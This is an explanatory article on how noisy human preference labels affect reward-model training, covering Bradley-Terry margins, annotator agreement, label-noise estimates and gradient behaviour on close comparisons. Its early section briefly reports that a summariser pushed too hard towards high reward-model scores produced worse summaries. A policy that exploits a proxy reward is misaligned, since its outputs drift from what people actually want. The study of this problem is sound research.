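# Noisy human preference labels and filtering by reward margin in reward-model training

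## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and the margin

A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a single score. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores to improve a language model, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use this method because much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down as a rule. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a story is engaging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the story example to explain why developers still pay for human judgments.

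An early and influential version for language models appeared in OpenAI's 2020 work *learning to summarize with human feedback*. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and picked the better one each time. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their picks, then trained a summariser to score highly on it. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. But when OpenAI pushed the summariser too hard towards high scores, the summaries got worse, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer.

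Developers still optimise language models against reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows a language model's initial training on text, includes a stage that uses an openly released reward model. Its prompts come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 public set of about 160,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The recipe's developers describe the reward model's scores as unbounded and noisy, and note that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

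### One prompt, two answers, one choice

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer the annotator chose and which they rejected. To make a pair, a developer samples two answers to a prompt from one or more language models and asks a person to choose one.

How hard a pair is to judge depends largely on where its two answers come from. Two samples from the same model tend to resemble each other, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) observes that most pairs made this way show only a weak preference. The HelpSteer3-Preference team instead drew answers from 17 models and always paired answers from two different models. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a reward model coarse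 habits of refusal or format and nothing about subtle truthfulness. Annotators make the most mistakes on close comparisons, but a reward model can also learn some of the finer distinctions from them.

The label records only which of the two answers the annotator preferred. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Both answers may be wrong, with the annotator picking the one that is less wrong, clearer, or safer.

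### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model: the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. Paired comparisons had many uses before researchers applied them to chatbots, and Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sports competitions as the most notable.

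Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, so the model predicts that 69% of people would prefer A. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers have to judge a reward model in other ways, such as by its accuracy on pairs held out of training.

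Training minimises the log loss, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the annotator chose A, the loss on the example pair is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the annotator chose B, it is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the data set.

If 69 out of 100 people chose A over B, the average loss on that pair would be lowest when A's score was about 0.8 higher than B's. In general, the best difference is the log-odds of the human vote, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of people who choose A. So under the Bradley-Terry model, a small difference between scores is sometimes correct because people are split.

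Most preference datasets, however, have only one label per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, no matter how large it gets, whether the label is right or wrong. Only the rest of the data limits the difference, because similar answers have won some comparisons there and lost others.

The model also simplifies how people choose. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number can capture them, that only the difference in scores matters, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is. These assumptions often fail in practice. The assumption about annotators is the most troublesome for noisy data, because the loss gives a careless annotator's labels the same weight as a careful one's. The loss also doesn't account for how far apart two answers are in quality. *Act-Adaptive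 Margin* (2025) illustrates this limitation with role-playing dialogue, where the gap between the chosen and the rejected reply varies a good deal from pair to pair.

### Three ways to say how close a comparison is

People who work with preference data use "margin" and "strength" loosely, and it is easy to mix up three different quantities.

- **Signed margin**: the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. It is negative when the reward model ranks the two answers the other way round from the label.
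- **Absolute margin**: the size of the score difference, regardless of the label. It is near zero when the reward model scores the two answers almost alike.
- **Stated strength**: the annotator's own grade of how much better the chosen answer is.

In an invented example, a prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is friendly and well organised but gives a limit of two weeks, which is unsafe. Answer B is a curt sentence that recommends a few days. The reward model has learned to favour well-organised answers, so it scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. An annotator who knows about food safety chooses B and marks it "much better", the top grade on a three-step scale. The signed margin is $0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8$, the absolute margin is 0.8 and the stated strength is 3. A second annotator misses the error and chooses A as "slightly better". The signed margin is then $+0.8$ and the stated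 strength is 1, but the absolute margin is still 0.8 because it doesn't depend on the label.

Both margins depend on the reward model and will change if a developer retrains it. Retraining doesn't change the preference strength an annotator states, but that rating is available only if someone collected and kept it. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales, and adds that the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" labels before training.

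A grade of "slightly better" from one group of annotators may not mean the same as "slightly better" from another. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 pairs, three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 to +3, with no zero on the scale. Wang and colleagues averaged the three grades that agreed best and rounded the result, which gave some pairs a zero. They kept those pairs in the public release but left them out of reward-model training. The grades clustered around "better" on general, science and coding prompts, but near a tie on multilingual prompts, which a different company's annotators handled. The team suspects that the two companies trained their annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

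### Ambiguous pairs and mislabelled pairs

A small or negative margin could mean that a pair is mislabelled, so that its recorded label goes against what most people in the population would choose, or just that it is ambiguous, so that people from that population would split nearly evenly on it.

Pairs from HH-RLHF show the contrast. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged each pair's signed margin across them. (They call this average "preference strength", which is not the stated strength defined above.) In one pair, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. Both answers are one-line questions, one about the kind of running and the other about the kind of programme, and the average margin is 0.0027. It is hard to see what the correct label would be. For a prompt about how to study efficiently for a test, the average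 is −5.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would have about a 0.3% chance of making the recorded choice, and Wang and colleagues class the pair as incorrect. The average is 9.16 for a pair in which the user asks for a singer's home address and the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that supplied one.

Mislabelled and ambiguous pairs call for different remedies. A mislabelled pair has a correct label, which more annotators could supply. When a pair is ambiguous, annotators are about equally likely to choose either response, so more labels can show that the split is even but can't establish a correct label.

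The margin is evidence about which kind a pair belongs to, but not proof. Both kinds are defined by how people judge the pair, and the margin comes from a model that may be wrong about that. In the rice example, a good label has a negative margin. Only repeated labels directly measure how people split, and few datasets have them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that do, including HelpSteer3-Preference.

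A mislabelled pair doesn't imply a careless annotator. If 75% of people prefer A, one honest annotator in four will choose B, and the pair is then mislabelled by the definition above. The definition also depends on the population, since doctors may agree on a pair that divides the general public. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews the argument that disagreement between annotators often reflects an ambiguous text, a different reading of it, or different values, and so isn't simply measurement error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, even with structured annotation protocols. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded choices express no real preference, which would mean that some apparent disagreements are neither errors nor differences of opinion.

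### The policy, DPO and the implicit reward

The policy is the language model that developers train, or whose answers they select, using the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. A developer can also leave the policy's weights unchanged, sample several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

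Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy. DPO puts this expression in place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry log loss, which can then be applied directly to the policy.

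The implicit reward is the score that a DPO-trained policy $\pi$ assigns to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ through its log-probability ratio to the reference model:

$$s_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \, \bigl[ \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_0(y \mid x) \bigr],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages drift. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.3, and the signed margin is again 0.8. Anyone who trains with DPO can therefore compute margins, and filter by them, just as with a reward model.

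### A running example

The later arithmetic uses an invented data set of 100,000 pairs with one label each. Half of the pairs are clear, meaning 95% of people would choose the same answer. Another 30% lean one way, with 75% of people choosing the same answer, and the remaining 20% are toss-ups.

| Kind of pair | Number | Share choosing the more popular answer | Best absolute margin | Expected number mislabelled |
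|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50,000 | 95% | 2.94 | 2,500 |
| Leaning | 30,000 | 75% | 1.10 | 7,500 |
| Toss-up | 20,000 | 50% | 0 | none (no majority) |

The fourth column gives the log-odds of the vote, which is the reward difference at which a reward model would predict the split in people's choices exactly. The set contains 20,000 ambiguous pairs and about 10,000 mislabelled ones. Three quarters of the mislabelled pairs come from ordinary minority opinion on leaning pairs. Even a perfect reward model's predictions would differ from many of these labels.

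Suppose a developer trains a reward model on data like this, and its accuracy on held-out pairs rises, then plateaus despite further training. A colleague proposes dropping the pairs with the smallest margins and retraining. This is close to common practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes the field as already filtering out or down-weighting items with high disagreement.

But "smallest" could refer to the absolute margin or the signed margin. Assume first that the reward model's scores are perfect. If the developer sorted by absolute margin, the first 20,000 pairs removed would be the toss-ups, and all 10,000 mislabelled pairs would stay. If the developer sorted by signed margin, the mislabelled pairs would be removed first, at −2.94 and −1.10, followed by the toss-ups. In practice the scores are imperfect, because they come from the model whose accuracy has stalled,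 and that model was trained on the labels now under suspicion.

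## Measuring how noisy the labels are

The developer can't use the stalled reward model to measure how noisy its training labels are. Independent evidence has to come mostly from people, such as a second annotator judging the same pair, an expert, or the original annotator a few days later. Software can also flag labels that look unlikely. Each method measures something different, so a 70% result from one doesn't mean the same as 70% from another.

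### Two annotators on the same pair

The agreement rate is how often two annotators give the same label to the same pair. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer A, two people picked at random both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the expected agreement rate is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

In the running example, the agreement rate is 90.5% on clear pairs, 62.5% on leaning pairs and 50% on toss-ups, or 74% over the whole set. But very different data could also give 74%. If 85% of people chose the same answer on every pair, 15% of the pairs would be mislabelled and none would be ambiguous. If everyone agreed on 48% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, over half would be ambiguous and none mislabelled. The agreement rate limits how accurate a reward model can look against single labels, but a developer can't tell from it whether the noise comes from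 mislabelled or ambiguous pairs.

In 2022, OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired without its screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, reports close to 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 random samples.

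Some published agreement figures are much lower because they count ties. When people compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and named opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of comparisons, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did not let annotators call a tie, because they wanted them to look harder for small differences. Some choices on near-ties are therefore probably little better than guesses.

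Unclear instructions also lower agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used three expert annotators per example. When they were told to count omissions as well as errors, and to focus on major ones, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

Many datasets report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

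With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. For graded scales, developers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "A is much better" and "B is much better" far more than one between "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better". But both disagreements produce opposite training labels, so a dataset can have a high weighted kappa and still contain many contradictory labels on close pairs.

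Cleaning the data before calculating kappa raises it considerably. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average grade rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Their kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was likewise calculated after removing outlying grades and high-disagreement pairs. For a developer with raw labels, the comparable figure is 0.489.

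### Experts and other groups

Two annotators can agree often because they make the same mistakes. For example, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the work behind HH-RLHF, reports that crowd workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Comparing their labels with those of someone who tests the links would reveal this mistake, but comparing them with a second crowd worker's labels might not.

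Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. The researchers suspected this sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They had already dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preferences, which should have raised agreement.

OpenAI's 72.6% is agreement among labellers, while Anthropic's 63% is agreement between labellers and researchers, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's labels were cleaner. The companies also selected workers differently, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out. Anthropic spot-checked their writing, whereas OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria.

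Experts can disagree with each other too. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) re-analysed MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of about 10,000 pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate label. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

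Jha attributes this to the choice of annotators, but chance could explain much of it. Suppose four people from a single population label each pair in the running example, and a developer splits them at random into two groups of two. When the members of each group agree with each other, the two groups still pick opposite winners about 8% of the time, mostly on toss-ups and leaning pairs. To show that experts differ from the crowd, a study has to find that they disagree with it more often than two randomly formed groups disagree with each other.

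### The same annotator twice

Having the same person judge a pair twice rules out differences between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

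People repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". The groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, so not all of the 32% of preferences that weren't repeated across both groups were reversals. Even so, many preferences changed within three days, although people were judging answers to their own questions.

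### Flagging labels with a classifier

The methods above all require new labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise from existing labels in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, as background for their training method, SelectiveRM. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets and divided the number of flagged samples by the total.

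| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab starts from a classifier's predicted probabilities, ideally for samples that the classifier didn't train on. For each label, it sets a threshold equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that label on samples that carry it. A sample labelled "good" is suspect when its predicted probability of being "bad" exceeds the threshold for "bad".

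A flag therefore means that the label and the classifier disagree, and the classifier may be the one that is wrong. The threshold might be 0.9 for a strong classifier, so that only confident contradictions count, and 0.52 for a weak one. A classifier that couldn't predict the labels at all would contradict about half of them, even if every label were correct. The 47.77% for SHP, which comes from online forums, is close to that level. The labels could be nearly random, or the classifier could have failed to learn what forum users like.

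The HH-RLHF figure may also count correct labels as noise. SelectiveRM scores answers one at a time, and 321,600 is about twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF, so the classifier was probably given each answer alone, marked as chosen or rejected, without the answer it had been compared with. A mediocre answer can be chosen because the other was worse, and a good one can be rejected because the other was better. Such a classifier could flag both labels as wrong even though they are correct. HelpSteer's annotators rated answers individually, so its labels don't depend on a second answer. The gap between 3.58% and 38.97% is therefore a poor guide to how much more careful HelpSteer's annotators were.

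An unflagged label can also be wrong. If annotators consistently reward dead links, a classifier will learn to expect it.

Statistical methods can also flag people instead of labels. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed showing chatbot users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. They assume that a user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

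where $\mu$ is the rate for a fully attentive user and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1. If attentive users pick the stronger model 70% of the time and one user picks it 55% of the time, that user's estimated attentiveness is 0.25. The estimate needs many choices per user and a good value for $\mu$, which Cai and Li suggest getting from a few dozen expert labels. It could also mistake an attentive user with unusual tastes for a careless one.

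### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels that HelpSteer2's public release had left out. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them had marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

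The researchers developed a list of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently coded 50 more pairs from each. The list has ten categories in four groups. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
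| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

In one example of verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another prompt, which was underspecified, told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer described what such a server does, the other displayed a database prompt and waited for input, and neither interpretation is clearly wrong.

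Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Using the majority label would lose nothing if disagreement were random error, but when it reflects taste, the majority label discards the minority's preferences and the policy learns to serve only the majority.

The table is good evidence that many dissenting labels are reasonable, but weaker evidence about what caused them. The researchers inferred causes from the text of the answers. Answers often differ in length even in pairs on which everyone agrees, so it is hard to know how often length was the reason without coding those pairs too. The coders agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Taste also can't easily explain why people reverse their own choices within three days.

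Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models handle diverging pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. On MultiPref, the majority-trained model gave its favoured answer a 79% chance of being preferred, on average, when the pair had an agreed winner, and 66% when annotators agreed on a tie. On diverging pairs, the models favoured one answer about as strongly as on pairs with an agreed winner, even when trained on every annotator's label.

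The researchers also tested whether a small absolute margin could identify divided pairs, those on which annotators had strong, opposite preferences. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49. Models that learn from the divided votes scored higher.

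This is a serious problem for the colleague's proposal to drop the pairs with the smallest margins. Margins shrank somewhat when people agreed that two answers were about equal, but not when people cared about the difference and disagreed. A filter on absolute margin may therefore remove pairs that nobody feels strongly about and keep the controversial ones.

### The case for majority labels

A reward model still has to give each answer a single score, and one good reason to train it on the majority's choice is that voting removes many mistakes. With three labels per pair in the running example, the expected number of mislabelled pairs falls from 10,000 to about 5,000. However, this takes three times as many labels, and it doesn't help with toss-ups, which still get a definite winner.

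Zhang and colleagues' own results also give little reason to avoid majority labels if accuracy is the goal. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices 66.3% of the time, against 64.8% for the model trained on every label. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. These differences are too small to show that majority labels are better.

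Contradictory labels may teach reward models irrelevant cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found in early experiments that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up on cues such as text formatting. Clear annotation protocols and verified labels improved its models on every benchmark it used. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded pairs that divided annotators because it couldn't confidently estimate a correct label for them.

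These arguments support training on the majority label, but not discarding the individual votes. A 3–0 majority gives the same label as a 2–1 majority but is much stronger evidence for it. Jha couldn't run his analysis on two of the four datasets he tried, in one case because the public release no longer identified individual annotators.

### Double-labelling a sample

A developer with one label per pair can estimate the agreement rate by collecting a second label on a few hundred pairs. For an agreement rate $a$ measured on $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Near 74% agreement, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 75 pairs, 5 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. Three hundred pairs is a sensible start, or 300 for each kind of prompt that needs its own estimate.

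1. **Draw the pairs at random.** A sample of low-margin pairs would say little about the whole set. Spread the work over many annotators, and hide the original label.

2. **Collect reasons with the choices.** HelpSteer3-Preference asked for one or two sentences per choice and let annotators mark a pair as having no valid response. Allow ties in this sample, even if the main task forbids them, and report exact agreement and opposite choices separately.

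3. **Look for slips.** At 74% agreement, 300 pairs yield about 78 disagreements. Give these back to the same annotators after several days with the answers in reverse order, mixed with pairs on which they agreed. If someone switches and names a fact they had missed, such as the unsafe two-week limit for rice, the first label was a slip. If they switch without a clear reason, they probably have no stable preference. Add a few pairs of identical answers to catch inattention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both checks in a task where people rated how similar two answers were, and 46 of 48 judgments on identical answers received the top score.

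4. **Look for unclear prompts and instructions.** When both annotators stand by their choices, compare their reasons. If they read the request differently, or applied different rules, clarify the instructions and give the pair to new annotators. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, has two annotators label independently and then discuss discrepancies using written guidelines, with unresolved cases going to other teams. Save the original votes before any discussion, because a consensus reached by applying guidelines doesn't show what people prefer.

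5. **Treat what remains as taste, and count it.** If annotators understand the request in the same way and still disagree about length or tone, record the split. To estimate how common such splits are, collect five labels on each of the 300 pairs. In the running example, 24% of pairs would divide 3–2. That would be 17% if 85% of people agreed on every pair, and 33% if the data mixed unanimous pairs with pure toss-ups, although all three sets have the same 74% agreement rate.

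## What a close comparison does to the gradient

For each label, the gradient of the loss determines which way and how strongly training pushes the difference between the reward model's two scores. At the start of training, close and clear pairs produce gradients of the same size, but a label on a close pair is much more likely to push the scores the wrong way.

### Prediction minus label

Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the score difference and $q = \sigma(d)$ the predicted chance that a person chooses A. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The log loss is then

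$$\mathcal{L} = -y \ln q - (1-y)\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of the logistic function is $q(1-q)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dd} = \left(-\frac{y}{q} + \frac{1-y}{1-q}\right) q(1-q) = q - y.$$

The gradient is the prediction minus the label. Training moves the score difference $d$ in the opposite direction, so a negative gradient raises A's score relative to B's. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the prediction is 0.69. A vote for A gives a gradient of −0.31, and a vote for B gives 0.69.

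If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the label averages $p$, so the gradient has mean $q - p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variance depends only on $p$ and is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly.

Suppose the model starts with a margin of zero, so $q = 0.5$ and every label gives a gradient of either −0.5 or +0.5. How well one label shows the right direction depends on the squared signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared mean divided by the variance:

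$$\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

| Share preferring A | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | Squared signal-to-noise ratio | Labels needed for a 95% chance of the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | no majority exists |
| 55% | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.010 | about 270 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 90% | −0.40 | 0.30 | 1.78 | 3 |
| 95% | −0.45 | 0.22 | 4.26 | 1 |

Averaging $n$ labels multiplies the squared signal-to-noise ratio by $n$. One label on the 90% pair therefore indicates the gradient's direction about as reliably as 176 labels on the 55% pair.

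Nobody collects 270 labels on one pair, but a reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs. If hundreds of pairs compare a short answer with a slightly longer one, their gradients act on many of the same weights, so the model can learn a 55% tendency even if each pair has only one label.

Later in training, the gradients are no longer equal in size. Once the model predicts 95% on a clear pair, a majority label gives a gradient of −0.05, while a minority label gives 0.95, which is 19 times as large. The gradients still balance on average because majority labels are 19 times as common. If a reward model fitted the running example perfectly, the toss-ups, which are 20% of the pairs, would produce 38% of the total gradient variance. The leaning pairs would produce 43%, and the clear half of the data 18%.

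### Answers that look alike

Those percentages assume that every pair's score difference responds equally to a change in the weights. In practice it doesn't. The full gradient for the weights $\theta$ is

$$(q-y)\,\nabla_\theta (r_A - r_B),$$

and Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied the second factor. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer turns that into a score. For the final layer's weights, the size of the second factor is exactly the distance between the two representations. When the researchers grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradients were still larger for pairs whose representations were further apart.

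People can agree on which of two answers is better even when the answers look alike. For example, two programs may differ by a single line that makes the second one fail. Almost everyone who runs them will prefer the first, but the pair produces a weak gradient even if the reward model ranks the two programs wrongly. Xie and colleagues rescaled the loss to offset this. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

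The same effect probably reduces the noise from toss-ups whose answers are nearly identical, such as the two one-line questions about a running routine in HH-RLHF. The 38% figure may therefore be too high for real data. Toss-ups between very different answers would still produce large, noisy gradients, though.

### Why close pairs are also informative

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the noise from close pairs is unbiased. The mean gradient, $q - p$, is zero exactly when the prediction matches the human split. Individual labels push the score difference above or below that point, but the pushes cancel out over enough independent labels.

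Close pairs are also the most informative about the exact size of the score difference. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for one label equals the variance of the gradient at the correct prediction, again $p(1-p)$. With $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 labels on a 55% pair, the estimated reward difference would typically be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. On a 90% pair, it would be 2.20 with a standard error of 0.33. The estimate for the 90% pair is less precise but leaves no doubt about which answer people prefer, whereas the true difference on the 55% pair is so small that the developer still can't be confident.

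A label on a close pair gives little information about which answer is better but a lot about how large the difference is. Near an even split, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is the squared true difference times the Fisher information, or about $d^2/4$. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better, even though each label still measures the size of the difference about as precisely.

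Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used Fisher information to choose which pairs to label next. They compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about how good either player is. In their formula, $p(1-p)$ multiplies a term that grows with the difference between the answers' representations, so the best pairs have a small absolute margin, which makes the outcome uncertain, and also differ in ways the model hasn't yet learned to score. They tested several selection rules on HH-RLHF prompts, with existing reward models standing in for human annotators. Rules based on the full formula did better than choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50%.

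Some evidence also suggests that real close comparisons can train a useful reward model. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made preference pairs from answers on the question-and-answer network StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They grouped the pairs by vote gap and trained a separate model on each group. On RewardBench, the model trained on gaps of one or two votes scored 79.9%, against 84.2% to 85.5% for the groups with larger gaps. On RM-Bench, which tests finer distinctions, the order was reversed, with 75.2% for the smallest gaps and 71.1% for gaps of 11 or more. Results on three other benchmarks differed by only a few points.

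However, a small vote gap doesn't necessarily mean readers are divided. An answer to an obscure question may win by two votes because only two people voted. The experiment is good evidence against discarding forum pairs for having small vote gaps, but weaker evidence about pairs on which many people would split evenly.

### Random flips and errors that depend on content

Noise that averages out adds variance, which a developer can reduce by collecting more data. Bias is an error in the average itself, so collecting more labels from the same source does not remove it.

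Suppose a software fault swaps a share $\epsilon$ of labels at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes $p'$, where

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\epsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If the fault swaps 20% of labels, a 95% majority becomes 77%, and the best margin falls from 2.94 to 1.21. A 75% majority becomes 65%, and its best margin falls from 1.10 to 0.62. The best margin for toss-ups stays at zero. At any flip rate below 50%, the margins shrink but keep their order. However, the reward model needs more data. On the clear pairs, the squared signal-to-noise ratio falls from 4.26 to 0.41, so it takes about ten times as many labels to establish the direction of the preference equally well.

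Errors that depend on an answer's content can reverse which answer ranks higher. HH-RLHF's crowd workers, for example, favoured answers with dead links. Suppose that 70% of people who test the links prefer an answer without them, but 60% of annotators don't test them, and 80% of those choose the answer with links. The answer with dead links then wins 60% of the votes. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly will score that answer 0.41 higher than the other, when it should score it 0.85 lower. Another 10,000 labels from the same annotators would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong ranking.

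Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models such errors by writing the log-odds of a choice as

$$\eta + \beta \Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a person would find on careful reflection, and $\beta$ is how much attention they give to it. The term $\eta$ is a pull towards one answer for other reasons, such as its format or position. An even split in the votes can mean that the answers are about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close". It can also mean that one answer is much better but annotators don't notice, which is "hard because hidden". The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

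This distinction limits the argument from Fisher information. In Xing's model, the information about $\Delta$ in one label is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, so halving the annotators' attention leaves a quarter of the information. If they ignore the difference that matters, an even split carries no information about it. Giving annotators more time or better tools could then help more than collecting more votes.

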